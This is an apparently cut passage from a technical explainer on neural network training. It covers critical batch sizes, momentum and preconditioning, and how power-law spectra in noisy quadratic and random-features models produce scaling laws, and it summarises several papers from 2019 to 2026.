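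At r = 1 and γ = 1, a single step with a batch of 500,000 examples reaches the target. Training in this model amounts to estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution, so no method can reach the target with fewer examples. Plain SGD with a constant learning rate takes twelve times as many. Zhang and colleagues found that a learning rate schedule with 50 optimised pieces removes nearly all of this excess at small batch sizes but doesn't help at large ones.

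The simulations used a fine grid search to tune the learning rate and momentum for each batch size. The resulting predictions for real networks were that momentum should help only at large batch sizes, while preconditioning should extend perfect scaling further and also save some steps at small batch sizes.

### The test on real networks

Zhang and colleagues compared plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam and K-FAC each with and without momentum. They counted the steps to a fixed validation accuracy, or a fixed loss for the language model, on these tasks:

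| Network | Dataset | Training examples | Tuning trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | MNIST | 55,000 | 100 |
| Simple convolutional network | Fashion-MNIST | 55,000 | 100 |
| ResNet8 | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 100 |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 200 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 200 |
| Two-layer transformer | LM1B (text) | about 30 million | 100 |

The trials are random-search runs that did not diverge. Every combination of network, optimiser and batch size had its own search. Separate searches matter because a learning rate carried over from a small batch would make large batches look worse than they are.

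On every task, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps needed, but the steps levelled off at larger batch sizes. SGD with momentum took as many steps as plain SGD up to the batch size where plain SGD stopped scaling, and fewer beyond it. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size on every task. The prediction that preconditioning saves steps at small batch sizes held less consistently, as Adam and K-FAC each did so on some tasks but not all. For ResNet32, the differences between optimisers shrank a lot when the target was training accuracy instead of validation accuracy, so part of the advantage on that task may have had little to do with optimisation speed.

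Experiments on the simple network and ResNet8 also tested two more detailed predictions. The best learning rate for plain SGD rose linearly with the batch size and then flattened. An exponential moving average of the parameters reduced the number of training steps needed at small batch sizes but stopped helping at large ones, as expected if averaging only suppresses noise.

A quadratic model that runs in seconds thus predicted the ordering of the optimisers mostly correctly. But its noise is purely additive, and two papers from 2026 show how much that matters.

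### Two theories of momentum

Morwani, Meterez and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Efficiency and Serial Runtime Tradeoffs for Stochastic Momentum Methods*, studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs and no label noise, so the best weights predict every target exactly and only multiplicative noise remains. They proved that, up to constant factors, the fraction of the error that heavy-ball momentum removes per step is at most

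$$\min\left\{\frac{B\,\lambda_{\min}}{\mathrm{Tr}(H)},\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}\right\}$$

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest curvatures. Below the crossover, doubling the batch can at best halve the steps, so momentum never needs less total computation than well-tuned SGD. It does keep that efficiency up to a batch of about √κ × Tr(H)/λ_max, a factor of √κ further than SGD.

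For the 10,000-mode spectrum, these thresholds are about 10 for SGD and 980 for momentum. With additive noise, the threshold for SGD without momentum reached 900 on the same spectrum. Without label noise, there is no loss floor to lower, so only stability limits γ/B, and SGD reaches its largest useful learning rate at a much smaller batch size.

Morwani and colleagues also analysed accelerated SGD, a family of methods that gives the current gradient an extra, adjustable weight on top of the momentum. How much this helps depends on the spectrum. With N modes and a capacity exponent q above 1, the minimum number of steps at batch size one is of order N^(q²/(2q−1)), against N^q for SGD. For q = 2 and N = 10,000, ignoring constants, SGD needs 100 million steps at batch size one and accelerated SGD needs about 200,000. Momentum can reduce the number of steps to 10,000 with a batch of 10,000, but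 this still uses 100 million examples. Accelerated SGD can reach 10,000 steps with a batch of 100, using a million examples, about five times as many as at batch size one. Its computational advantage is greatest at small batches. These figures are limits on what the methods could achieve, and there is no proof that they achieve them. Simulated regressions with q = 2 and 50,000 dimensions showed the same pattern.

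Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where acceleration pays. They kept the label noise, took an infinite power-law spectrum with q above 1, and asked for the lowest loss on a fixed budget of D examples. For SGD and heavy-ball momentum, the loss after K steps is of order

$$\left(\gamma_{\text{eff}}K\right)^{-(p-1)/q} + \frac{\sigma^2\gamma_{\text{eff}}}{B}$$

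where γ_eff is γ for SGD and γ/(1−β) for momentum. Balancing the two terms gives a loss that falls as D^(−c), with c = (p−1)/(p−1+q), and a best ratio γ_eff/B of order D^(−c). SGD can hold that ratio only while γ is below its stability limit, so its critical batch size grows as D^c. Momentum can raise γ_eff in proportion to B, until its memory of 1/(1−β) steps becomes about as long as the whole run. Its critical batch size grows as D^((1+c)/2).

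Nesterov's variant of momentum computes the gradient at the point where the current velocity would carry the parameters. On a quadratic, this replaces β with β(1−γλ), which damps the steep modes more and leaves the flat ones nearly unchanged. Since the noise comes mostly from the steep modes, the noise term falls to σ²γ_eff^(1/q)/B when γ_eff is above 1. The loss can then fall faster with D than it can under SGD at any batch size. For p = 2.2 and q = 4, values used in the simulations, the exponent of this decay rises from 0.23 with SGD to 0.32 with Nesterov's method. With a million examples and constants ignored, SGD loses efficiency beyond a batch size of about 24 and heavy-ball momentum beyond about 4,900, while Nesterov's method does best near 570.

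Both papers find that heavy-ball momentum allows larger batches without using data more efficiently. Morwani and colleagues find acceleration most valuable at small batches, while Wang and colleagues find it valuable only at larger ones. Part of this difference comes from the algorithms, since Nesterov's method is the member of the accelerated family in which β fixes the extra weight. Label noise explains more of it. With noisy labels and small batches, the best γ_eff is below 1, where Nesterov's damping of the noise has no effect. Without label noise, γ_eff does not have to be reduced. The spectra also differ. Morwani and colleagues measure how quickly the last of finitely many modes converges, whereas in an infinite spectrum some modes always remain unlearned.

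The assumptions of Wang and colleagues seem more realistic for language models, since text is never fully predictable and the loss follows a power law. Their own neural network test, however, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet images. Heavy-ball momentum matched SGD's best loss over a much wider range of batch sizes than SGD itself did, and Nesterov's method beat both at large batch sizes.

### Critical batch sizes of language models

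In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) used Adam to train transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling predicts. On the hyperbola of McCandlish and colleagues, this batch size is a fifth of D_min/K_min, so it is not directly comparable with values of D_min/K_min.

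When model size and data grew together at about 20 tokens per parameter, the critical batch size followed 93.2 × N^0.47 sequences of 512 tokens, where N is the number of parameters in millions. That is about 1,000 sequences for 151 million parameters and 2,600 for 1.2 billion. Another comparison isolated the effect of model size by training the larger models only to the loss each reached after 3.07 billion tokens, the budget of the 151-million model. The exponent of N then dropped to 0.087, so making the model eight times larger raises the critical batch size by only a fifth. Training a 302-million model for longer raised it roughly as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. At that rate, ten times the data allows batches three times larger, and the run takes only 3.4 times as many steps.

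In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) used a different method and also found a power law in the amount of data, with no dependence on model size. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data, read off how much data each target loss would need, and fitted the hyperbola to the results. The hyperbola fitted well except at very small batch sizes.

Both results revise an earlier law from Kaplan's group, which predicts the critical batch size from the loss alone. The law followed a finding by McCandlish and colleagues that the noise scale of small recurrent language models depended on the loss and hardly on model size. A larger model trained on the same data reaches a lower loss, so the law would give it a larger critical batch size, but the measurements show almost no increase. Bergsma and colleagues found that the law holds only if model size, or the ratio of tokens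 to parameters, stays fixed.

Theory correctly predicts that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, D, but is less accurate about the exponent. For SGD with averaged parameters on noisy regression data, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues proved that the critical batch size grows as D^(1−q/min(p, 2q+1)) if p > q > 1, and stays at one if p ≤ q. In this theorem and that of Wang and colleagues, the exponent for SGD is never larger than the exponent with which loss falls as data increases. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives 0.37 for the loss exponent, below the 0.47 measured for the critical batch size. With heavy-ball momentum, the formula of Wang and colleagues would give a critical batch size exponent of 0.68. Neither theorem covers Adam, which has both momentum and preconditioning. The 2019 prediction about momentum does hold for Adam in the 151-million-parameter model,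 where switching off momentum made little difference at a batch of 64 sequences and more with each doubling of the batch size.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the law to set batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens. It calculates a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, and subtracts a 20% safety margin. For 10.4 billion training tokens, the law gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. But in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best loss at that budget was only 0.004 worse with 2 million tokens per batch than with smaller batches, so the law's constants probably do not transfer between training set-ups.

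The noise scale has predicted the critical batch size less accurately in language models than it did in 2018. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a more direct measurement by Merrill and colleagues from 2025. They restarted training from a checkpoint with various batch sizes and looked for the largest one that still matched the loss of a small-batch run after the same number of tokens. This critical batch size started small, grew quickly and then levelled off. The simple noise scale sometimes underestimated it by orders of magnitude and could follow a different trend.

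The hyperbola also fits poorly at very small batch sizes. It implies that a batch size of one uses data best, but in experiments by Bergsma and colleagues, a 610-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss, 2.563, with 252 sequences per batch. The loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences and 2.891 with 8,064, even though they tuned the weight decay for each batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) therefore fits a law with three terms, which allows the best batch size to be above one.

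Experiments on language models give some support to the quadratic's explanation for the bend, which is that the learning rate reaches its stability limit. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) tested at various points in training how far the learning rate could rise before the run became unstable. In a small GPT model, the actual learning rate was close to the limit for much more of the run at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 than at 256. Across five datasets, the batch size at which training first came close to the limit correlated with the critical batch size.

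## Why does the loss fall as a power law?

Without noise, gradient descent shrinks the error in each mode of a quadratic exponentially, which is eventually much faster than any power law. The loss can still fall as slowly as Kaplan's group measured in language models, because a large model has a huge number of modes that decay at very different speeds.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

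Take a quadratic with infinitely many modes and no noise. The n-th mode has curvature n^(−q) and starts with loss n^(−p). After K steps, the total loss is

$$L(K) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n^{-p}\left(1-\gamma n^{-q}\right)^{2K}$$

For a flat mode, the factor on the right is close to exp(−2γK/n^q). It is nearly zero when n^q is much smaller than 2γK and nearly one when n^q is much larger. The boundary between the learned and the unlearned modes is therefore near

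$$n^* = (2\gamma K)^{1/q}$$

K steps are enough to learn the first n* modes, where n* is proportional to K^(1/q). Nearly all of the remaining loss is in the modes beyond n*. Summing n^(−p) from n* onwards gives about n*^(−(p−1))/(p−1), which is proportional to K^(−(p−1)/q).

With p = 2, q = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, the boundary is at mode 100 after 1,000 steps. At that point, 0.03% of the initial loss remains in mode 25, 6% in mode 50, 37% in mode 100, 70% in mode 200 and 88% in mode 400.

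The boundary is gradual, so treating it as a sharp cut gets the constant slightly wrong. An integral does better. When K is large, neighbouring modes contribute nearly the same amount, and the sum is close to an integral over n. Substituting u = 2γK/n^q gives

$$\int_0^\infty n^{-p}\, e^{-2\gamma K/n^{q}}\,dn \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{p-1}{q}\right)(2\gamma K)^{-(p-1)/q}$$

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and here it only contributes a constant. In the example, the loss is 0.903 × K^(−2/3), or 0.0090 after 1,000 steps, while the sharp cut gives 0.0100. Even after ten steps, the integral is within 3% of the exact sum. Paquette and colleagues derive the same expression, including the constant, for one term in their random-features model.

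The loss curve has no characteristic time because there are always more modes left to learn. Taking eight times as many steps moves the boundary from mode 100 to mode 400 and cuts the loss to a quarter, and the next eightfold increase changes both by the same factors. The learning rate γ appears only in the product γK, so lowering it stretches the curve over more steps without changing the exponent.

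In a finite model with N modes, the power law ends after about N^q steps, when the boundary reaches the last mode. The loss then approaches its final value exponentially.

The loss can also follow a power law in time if curvature and initial loss fall exponentially across modes. If curvature fell as e^(−n) and initial loss as e^(−cn), the boundary after K steps would be near mode ln K, and the remaining loss would scale as K^(−c). But the loss would then fall exponentially with the number of modes in the model, whereas language models show a power law in size too. Power laws in curvature and initial loss explain the power laws in both time and size.

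### The loss that a small model keeps

In the simplest version of the theory, which Li and Maddison use, a model with N parameters trains the N steepest modes and leaves all the others at their initial values. However long it trains, it keeps the approximation error

$$\sum_{n=N+1}^{\infty} n^{-p} \;\approx\; \frac{N^{-(p-1)}}{p-1}$$

With p = 2, a model with 100 modes is left with a loss of about 0.01, and a model with 200 modes is left with half that.

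The loss exponent is p − 1 for model size N and (p − 1)/q for training time K. In both cases the remaining loss comes from modes that the model has not learned. The exponents differ only because the two resources add modes at different rates. Doubling N doubles the number of modes, but doubling K multiplies it by 2^(1/q), which is only about 1.6 for q = 1.5, because each further mode is flatter and takes longer to learn.

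All of this requires p to be greater than 1. If p is 1 or less, the sum of n^(−p) over all modes is infinite, and so are the initial loss and the loss of every finite model after any amount of training. Cutting the data off at a finite number of modes, M, makes the loss finite but doesn't restore the power law. With p = 1 and a trillion modes, a model with a million of them can remove about half of the loss, and one with a billion about three quarters, so the loss falls only with the logarithm of N. With p = 0.5, a model with 1% of the modes can remove 10% of the loss. Nearly all the loss is then in the last modes, so its size depends mainly on the cut-off.

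When p is only slightly above 1, the loss still falls as a power law, but very slowly. In this picture, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's group found for model size corresponds to p = 1.076. The flat modes far down the list are individually negligible, but together they account for much of the loss.

### Dividing a compute budget

Keep the batch size and learning rate fixed and drop all constants. Compute is then C = NK, and the loss that training can still remove is

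$$L(N,K) \approx N^{-(p-1)} + K^{-(p-1)/q}$$

If one of these terms is much larger than the other, moving some compute towards it lowers the total. At the best split they are therefore of similar size, which happens when N is about K^(1/q). The model then has about as many modes as it has time to learn. Replacing K by N^q in the budget gives C = N^(1+q), and so

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\frac{1}{1+q}}, \qquad K_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\frac{q}{1+q}}, \qquad L_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{-\frac{p-1}{1+q}}$$

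The source exponent p determines only how much the loss improves. It doesn't affect the split, because it enters both terms in the same way.

For p = 2, q = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, here are the losses for a budget of NK = 100,000, calculated from the sums over modes:

| Model size N | Steps K | Modes within reach, K^(1/q) | Approximation error | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 159 | 0.0198 | below 0.0001 | 0.0198 |
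| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0120 |
| 200 | 500 | 63 | 0.0050 | 0.0097 | 0.0147 |
| 400 | 250 | 40 | 0.0025 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

The smallest model finishes learning its 50 modes long before the compute runs out. The largest has 400 modes but learns only about the first 40. The best size is about 110 modes. In this example, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.4, and the loss falls as compute to the power −0.4. With ten times the compute, the model should be 2.5 times larger and train for four times as many steps, and the loss falls to 40% of what it was.

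The two-term formula counts some of the loss twice, because its bias term integrates over infinitely many modes, including those beyond N that are already in the approximation error. For N = 100 and K = 1,000, adding the two terms with their proper constants gives 0.0190 instead of 0.0120. The exponents are still right. For large N and K, the exact loss equals N^(−(p−1)) times a function of the ratio K/N^q, so the best value of that ratio is the same at every budget, about 0.76 in the example.

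Model size and the number of training steps should grow in equal proportion only if q = 1. If compute increases a thousandfold, the model should be 10 times larger and train for 100 times as many steps when q = 2, but be 100 times larger and train for 10 times as many steps when q = 0.5. The original recommendation from Kaplan's group, N ∝ C^0.73, would require a q of about 0.37.

The assumption of a fixed learning rate can fail when q is below 1, because the sum of the curvatures then keeps growing with N. When the noise comes from sampled data, that sum limits the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Larger models with small batches would then have to train at lower learning rates, which changes the best split of compute.

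### The term that Chinchilla leaves out

The bias depends on γK, where K is the number of steps, but the Chinchilla formula uses the amount of data, D, instead. The two agree if γ/B is constant, because the bias then depends only on the number of examples. With constants and the irreducible loss E included, the two-term formula becomes the Chinchilla formula. The match fails for very large batches, because raising γ further would make training unstable.

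A noisy quadratic also has a variance term, which Li and Maddison point out is missing from the Chinchilla formula. The omission is easy to miss when all the runs use similar, well-chosen settings. If γ/B is constant and the noise is additive, most of the variance soon settles at a floor, which a curve fit would include in E. But with a fixed learning rate, the floor varies with batch size, so a single value of E cannot account for it.

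### Power laws in training time

The derivation above assumes that modes are independent. With sampled data they are not, because gradient noise couples them. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, solved this case for a linear model that sees a fresh batch at every step. If the features are Gaussian and the best weights fit every target exactly, the expected loss after K steps is

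$$L(K) = \lambda^{\top} A^{K} v^2, \qquad A = (I-\gamma\Lambda)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{B}\left(\Lambda^2 + \lambda\lambda^{\top}\right)$$

Here λ lists the curvatures, Λ is the diagonal matrix of those curvatures, and v² lists the squared initial errors of the modes. The loss in this formula is the squared error without the usual factor of ½. The first part of A shrinks each mode separately, as in the noiseless sum. The γ²/B part comes from sampling, and its λλᵀ term carries noise from each mode to all the others.

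When γ²/B is small, only the first part matters, and the loss falls as K^(−(p−1)/q). Bordelon and Pehlevan derive this by finding the mode that contributes most to the remaining loss, near n = (2qγK/p)^(1/q), and approximating the integral around it. In the example with p = 2 and q = 1.5, that mode is about the 83rd after 1,000 steps.

Their formula also predicts that the loss falls exponentially, whatever the target function, if all N features have the same curvature and the learning rate is the best possible. Each step then multiplies the loss by (N + 1)/(N + 1 + B), where B is the batch size, so for small batches the loss falls to 37% of its starting value in about N/B steps. When they trained a linear model on 4,000 random features of real images to tell handwritten eights from nines, the loss instead fell as a power law.

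They also tested the exponent on neural networks. They took each network's linear approximation at initialisation, computed each mode's curvature and share of the task, and fitted power laws to both. The predicted slopes matched the test loss of networks with 500 units per layer on MNIST digits, and the prediction was also accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs. Deeper networks had a smaller q on MNIST and trained faster. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network beat a fully connected one because more of the task lay in its steep modes, which corresponds to a larger p. So the architecture can change either exponent. The match is somewhat better than expected, since the formula assumes fresh data at every step and these networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set.

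### Power laws in size and data

Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory works for any number of features, but it does not follow what happens to the approximation error as a model grows. Maloney and colleagues solved that problem for models trained to convergence on a fixed dataset. Their target gives random weights of similar size to all directions of the data. The loss in each mode is then proportional to its curvature, so p = q. For N random features, D training examples, and D larger than N, the test loss without regularisation is

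$$L \propto \frac{\Delta(N)}{1-N/D}, \qquad \text{where } \Delta \text{ solves } \; \sum_n \frac{\lambda_n}{\Delta + N\lambda_n} = 1$$

If N is larger than D, the two swap roles. Multiplying both sides of the equation for Δ by N makes it easier to interpret. Each mode then contributes a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the random features capture it, and these numbers must add up to N. So N random features capture roughly N modes. Δ measures what they miss, and it falls as N^(−(p−1)).

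The denominator makes the loss shoot up near N = D, where the model has barely enough parameters to fit every training example and overfits badly. A well-chosen penalty on large weights removes this spike. In simulations with the best penalty, the loss closely followed

$$L(N,D) = L_0\left(\frac1N + \frac1D\right)^{p-1}$$

For p = 2 and 1,000 examples, increasing the model from 1,000 features to a million only halves the loss. The number of model features and the number of examples should therefore grow in proportion. Maloney and colleagues give the intuition that one more example lets the model learn about one more feature of the data, which it needs one more parameter to represent.

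That agrees with Chinchilla's advice, but for a different reason. Here the dataset contains too little information, which limits learning even with unlimited training. An exact fit to D examples can learn roughly D modes, whereas one pass of SGD at a constant learning rate learns roughly D^(1/q). With a million examples and q = 1.5, the exact fit can learn roughly a million modes and SGD roughly ten thousand. At q = 1 the two counts have the same exponent, so the nearly equal exponents in the refitted Chinchilla formula cannot distinguish between a limit from the dataset and one from training time. Language models usually see each text only once, which favours training time as the explanation.

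Maloney and colleagues also studied the source of the power law in the curvatures. They computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix for CIFAR-10 images and for Wikipedia text converted to vectors by a language model's embedding layer. From about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, both sets followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude. For the images, the power law ended at the 3,072nd eigenvalue, because each image has 3,072 input values. Mapping the images to a larger number of random linear features did not extend it, since linear combinations of the same inputs add no new directions. It did extend further when the random layer included a ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero. This suggests why larger networks keep learning new modes even though the input has a fixed number of dimensions.

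Their data model has a finite number of modes, M, and the power law in the loss breaks down when N or D approaches M. Language models had shown no such breakdown, and they took this as a sign that N and D were still far below M. They summarized the mechanism as "power-law in, power-law out". The theory derives the power law in the loss from a power law in the data, which it assumes and does not explain.

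### All three limits in one model

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, put training time, model size and a finite dataset into one solvable model. It is again a linear regression on N random combinations of features, but gradient descent now trains it for a time t on D examples. When two of the resources are unlimited, the remaining one determines the loss:

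$$L \approx \begin{cases} t^{-(p-1)/q} & \text{limited by time}\\[2pt] D^{-\min(p-1,\,2q)} & \text{limited by data}\\[2pt] N^{-\min(p-1,\,2q)} & \text{limited by model size}\end{cases}$$

In noisy quadratic models, model size N, dataset size D and training time t each limit how many modes the model can learn. That number is proportional to N when model size is the limit, proportional to D when data is the limit, and about t^(1/q) when training time is the limit. If each batch is fresh, as in most language-model training, the dataset limit disappears, leaving only the limits from model size and time, plus the noise from small batches.

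The exponent 2q applies to very easy tasks, those with p above 2q + 1. It does not appear in the simpler model that trains exactly the N steepest modes. Random features capture even the steep modes slightly imperfectly, leaving roughly a fraction (n/N)^(2q) of the loss in mode n. If p is large enough, the first few modes hold so much of the total loss that these remainders outweigh everything beyond mode N. For q = 1.5, p would have to exceed 4. Bordelon and colleagues say that natural data rarely meet this condition.

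The same reasoning explains why, at equal compute, one larger model does better than the averaged predictions of several small ones. Averaging removes the differences that come from the small models' random features, but not the error they share from having too few features.

For tasks that are not very easy, their compute-optimal rule is N ∝ C^(1/(1+q)), as derived above. Simulations with models of 32 to 1,024 features agreed with it for several values of q. When q is above 1, training time should grow faster than model size, and they saw a small asymmetry of this kind in Hoffmann's results for language models. That support has since weakened, because the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues shows a very slight asymmetry in the opposite direction.

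Their image test trained a residual network, a common image classifier, to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic pictures. They estimated q at about 2.0 and p at about 1.15 from the network's linear approximation at initialisation. The predicted loss falls as C^(−0.05), so doubling the compute C should reduce it by about 3%. Networks restricted to their linear approximation followed this prediction closely. The loss fell considerably faster with ordinary training, which also changes the features.

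## How is the power-law random-features model solved?

A model that trains exactly the N steepest modes is convenient for theory, but the parameters of a network do not line up so neatly with the data. In the power-law random-features model, a random matrix decides which combinations of the data the parameters can use. Paquette and colleagues trained this model with SGD and derived how its expected loss depends on the model size N and the number of steps K, including the noise from small batches. (They write d for N and r for K.)

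### The model

Each example consists of M inputs, which are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. The n-th input has standard deviation n^(−α), so later inputs vary less and less. The target is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, with no label noise:

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{M} n^{-\beta}\, x_n$$

The model is trained on N features, each a random mixture of all the inputs, so it can't learn these weights one by one as a model trained directly on the inputs could. A matrix W with M rows and N columns maps the inputs to the features. Its entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/N, drawn once and then frozen. SGD trains only the N weights θ on the features, so the model is a two-layer linear network in which only the second layer learns.

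Through the features, the model gives input n the weight (Wθ)ₙ, where the correct weight would be n^(−β). Its expected squared error is therefore

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{M} n^{-2\alpha}\left((W\theta)_n - n^{-\beta}\right)^2$$

(This loss has no factor of ½.) Training starts at θ = 0, where input n contributes n^(−2α−2β) to the loss. Its curvature, before the mixing, is proportional to n^(−2α). The conversion to the exponents of the noisy quadratic is then

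$$q = 2\alpha, \qquad p = 2\alpha + 2\beta$$

The data complexity α sets how quickly the variance of the inputs falls, and the target complexity β (not the momentum factor) sets how much more weight the target gives to early inputs than to later ones. The earlier example with p = 2 and q = 1.5 has α = 0.75 and β = 0.25. Maloney, Roberts and Sully, who introduced this kind of set-up, studied targets with p = q, so β = 0.

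The number of inputs, M, must exceed the number of features, N, by at least a constant factor. If α is above ½, the input variances have a finite sum and M can be infinite. If α is below ½, the sum grows with M, and Paquette and colleagues let M grow in proportion to N.

SGD uses B fresh examples at every step and a constant learning rate. Paquette and colleagues sum the gradients of a batch instead of averaging them, so their learning rate is γ/B in the notation used here. They note that label noise would not change the scaling laws until the noise limits the loss, after which more compute or parameters do not help.

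### An equation for the expected loss

For a given W, the loss is an ordinary quadratic in θ, with N modes and N curvatures λ. Gaussian inputs produce multiplicative noise, whose variance in each mode is proportional to the current total loss. If m is the average squared error in a mode with curvature λ, one step of SGD changes it to

$$m_{k+1} = a\, m_k + \frac{\gamma^2\lambda}{B}\,L(k), \qquad a = (1-\gamma\lambda)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2\lambda^2}{B}$$

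The new error in the second term depends on the loss of all the modes together. Applying this rule K times, multiplying by λ and summing over the modes gives

$$L(K) = F(K) + \sum_{s=0}^{K-1}\varphi(K-1-s)\,L(s), \qquad \varphi(s) = \frac{\gamma^2}{B}\sum_n \lambda_n^2\, a_n^{\,s}$$

This is a Volterra equation, in which a function's present value depends on its past values. F is essentially the loss of gradient descent without noise, including the part that the model can never remove. The kernel φ(s) is how much the noise produced by one unit of loss adds to the loss s steps later. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) points out that the equation has this form because the noise of SGD scales with the current loss.

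Noise fades from the loss because later steps correct the error it adds to the parameters, as they do any other error. This takes a few steps along steep directions and much longer along flat ones. With α = 1, B = 1, γ = 0.25 and N large enough for the curvatures to be close to 1/n², one unit of loss at a single step causes a total of 0.25 units of extra loss over all later steps. About 80% of this comes within the next ten steps and 98% within a thousand.

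Training is stable only if that total, the sum of φ(s) over all s, is below 1. The exact condition consists of two inequalities:

$$\Phi = \sum_{s=0}^{\infty}\varphi(s) = \frac{\gamma}{2B}\sum_n \frac{\lambda_n}{1-\tfrac12\gamma\left(1+\tfrac1B\right)\lambda_n} < 1, \qquad \gamma\left(1+\tfrac1B\right) < 2$$

For small γ, Φ reduces to γTr(H)/(2B), the fraction that limited γ/B in the noisy quadratic. In the example, it reaches 1 at a learning rate of about 0.61.

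The equation also gives the final loss. After a very long run, L stops changing, so it equals the approximation error plus Φ times itself. The final loss is therefore the approximation error divided by 1 − Φ. In the example, this is a third above the approximation error. The labels contain no noise, but the part of the target that the features cannot represent has the same effect as label noise and keeps the parameters fluctuating.

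### Replacing the random matrix

The Volterra equation is exact for any particular W, but it contains the curvatures of that W, which have no formula. Random matrix theory can avoid this problem because the randomness in a large matrix mostly averages out.

Let D be the diagonal matrix of the input variances n^(−2α), and let H be the M × M matrix D^(1/2)WWᵀD^(1/2), whose nonzero eigenvalues are the N curvatures of the model. The resolvent of H is (H − z)^(−1) for complex z. It diverges as z approaches an eigenvalue, so its values around the eigenvalues determine them. Both F and φ can be written as integrals of the resolvent along a closed curve around the eigenvalues.

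The deterministic equivalent replaces this random matrix by a fixed diagonal one, whose n-th entry is

$$\frac{1}{n^{-2\alpha}\,m(z) - z}, \qquad \text{where}\quad m(z) = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac1N\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{j^{-2\alpha}}{j^{-2\alpha}m(z)-z}}$$

The function m appears on both sides, but a computer can find it by starting from m = 1 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If m were 1, the n-th entry would diverge at z = n^(−2α), as it would without mixing. The distance of m from 1 therefore measures how much the random matrix distorts the problem.

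Paquette and colleagues estimated this distance. Near the curvature of the n-th mode, it is of order n/N, so the steepest modes are almost unchanged and those near the N-th are noticeably distorted. The distortion spreads the n-th curvature over roughly a fraction n/N of its value, while the gap to the next curvature is roughly a fraction q/n. The spread exceeds the gap once n is well above √N. In a model with 10,000 parameters, roughly the first hundred curvatures are separate and close to n^(−2α), and the others merge into a continuous band. The remaining M − N eigenvalues are exactly zero and belong to directions that the features cannot represent.

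Paquette and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this replacement is accurate. They expect the ratio of the true expected loss to the loss from the deterministic equation to approach 1 at every step as N grows. Standard theorems show that the two resolvents agree in the limit of large matrices, but they don't bound the error tightly enough for a scaling law, in which the loss goes to zero as the model grows.

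In numerical tests, the predicted distribution of eigenvalues matched an average over 100 random matrices. In simulations with α = β and models of 200 to 12,800 parameters, the loss curves of SGD coincided with the solutions of the deterministic equation. The agreement was also good for β between −0.2 and 0.2.

The equation predicts an average over runs. A single run of a large model stays close to that average when α is below ½, but when α is above ½, individual runs keep fluctuating around it however large the model is.

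### The four terms

With the deterministic equivalent in place, the loss is, up to constant factors, the sum of four power laws:

| Term | In α and β | In p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | N^(−2α+max(0, 1−2β)) | N^(−min(p−1, q)) |
| Aligned features | K^(−(2α+2β−1)/(2α)) | K^(−(p−1)/q) |
| Distorted features (α and β above ½) | N^(−1) K^(−1+1/(2α)) | N^(−1) K^(−(q−1)/q) |
| SGD noise | K^(−2+1/(2α)) | K^(−(2q−1)/q) |

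The formulas with K hold while γK is between about 1 and N^(2α). SGD has barely started before then, and afterward the model has learned nearly everything it can, so only the approximation error matters.

The aligned term is the bias from the two-term law, which is the loss in modes that training has not reached yet. It would be the only term that depends on K if each feature were a single input and there were no SGD noise.

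The fourth term, the noise term, comes from the sum in the Volterra equation, which can be split at the middle of the run. Noise from the second half only multiplies the loss by a constant, because the loss was already near its present level when that noise arose. Noise from the first half comes mostly from the first steps, when the loss was large, and its effect after K steps is proportional to the kernel φ(K). Like the noiseless loss with p replaced by 2q, this kernel is a sum of contributions of n^(−2q) that each decay exponentially, so it falls as K^(−(2q−1)/q).

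The four formulas in the table take the learning rate as fixed. Kim and colleagues keep it in, for batches of one example, where K becomes γK in all three terms that contain it and the noise term gains an extra factor of γ:

$$\gamma\,(\gamma K)^{-2+\frac{1}{2\alpha}} \;=\; \gamma^{-1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}}\, K^{-2+\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

For α above ½, a higher learning rate γ makes this term smaller, because although it adds more noise at every step, it corrects the noise from the start of training sooner. For α below ½, the sum of the curvatures grows with the model, and γ has to shrink as N^(2α−1) to keep training stable. All the terms with K then also depend on model size.

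### What random mixing costs

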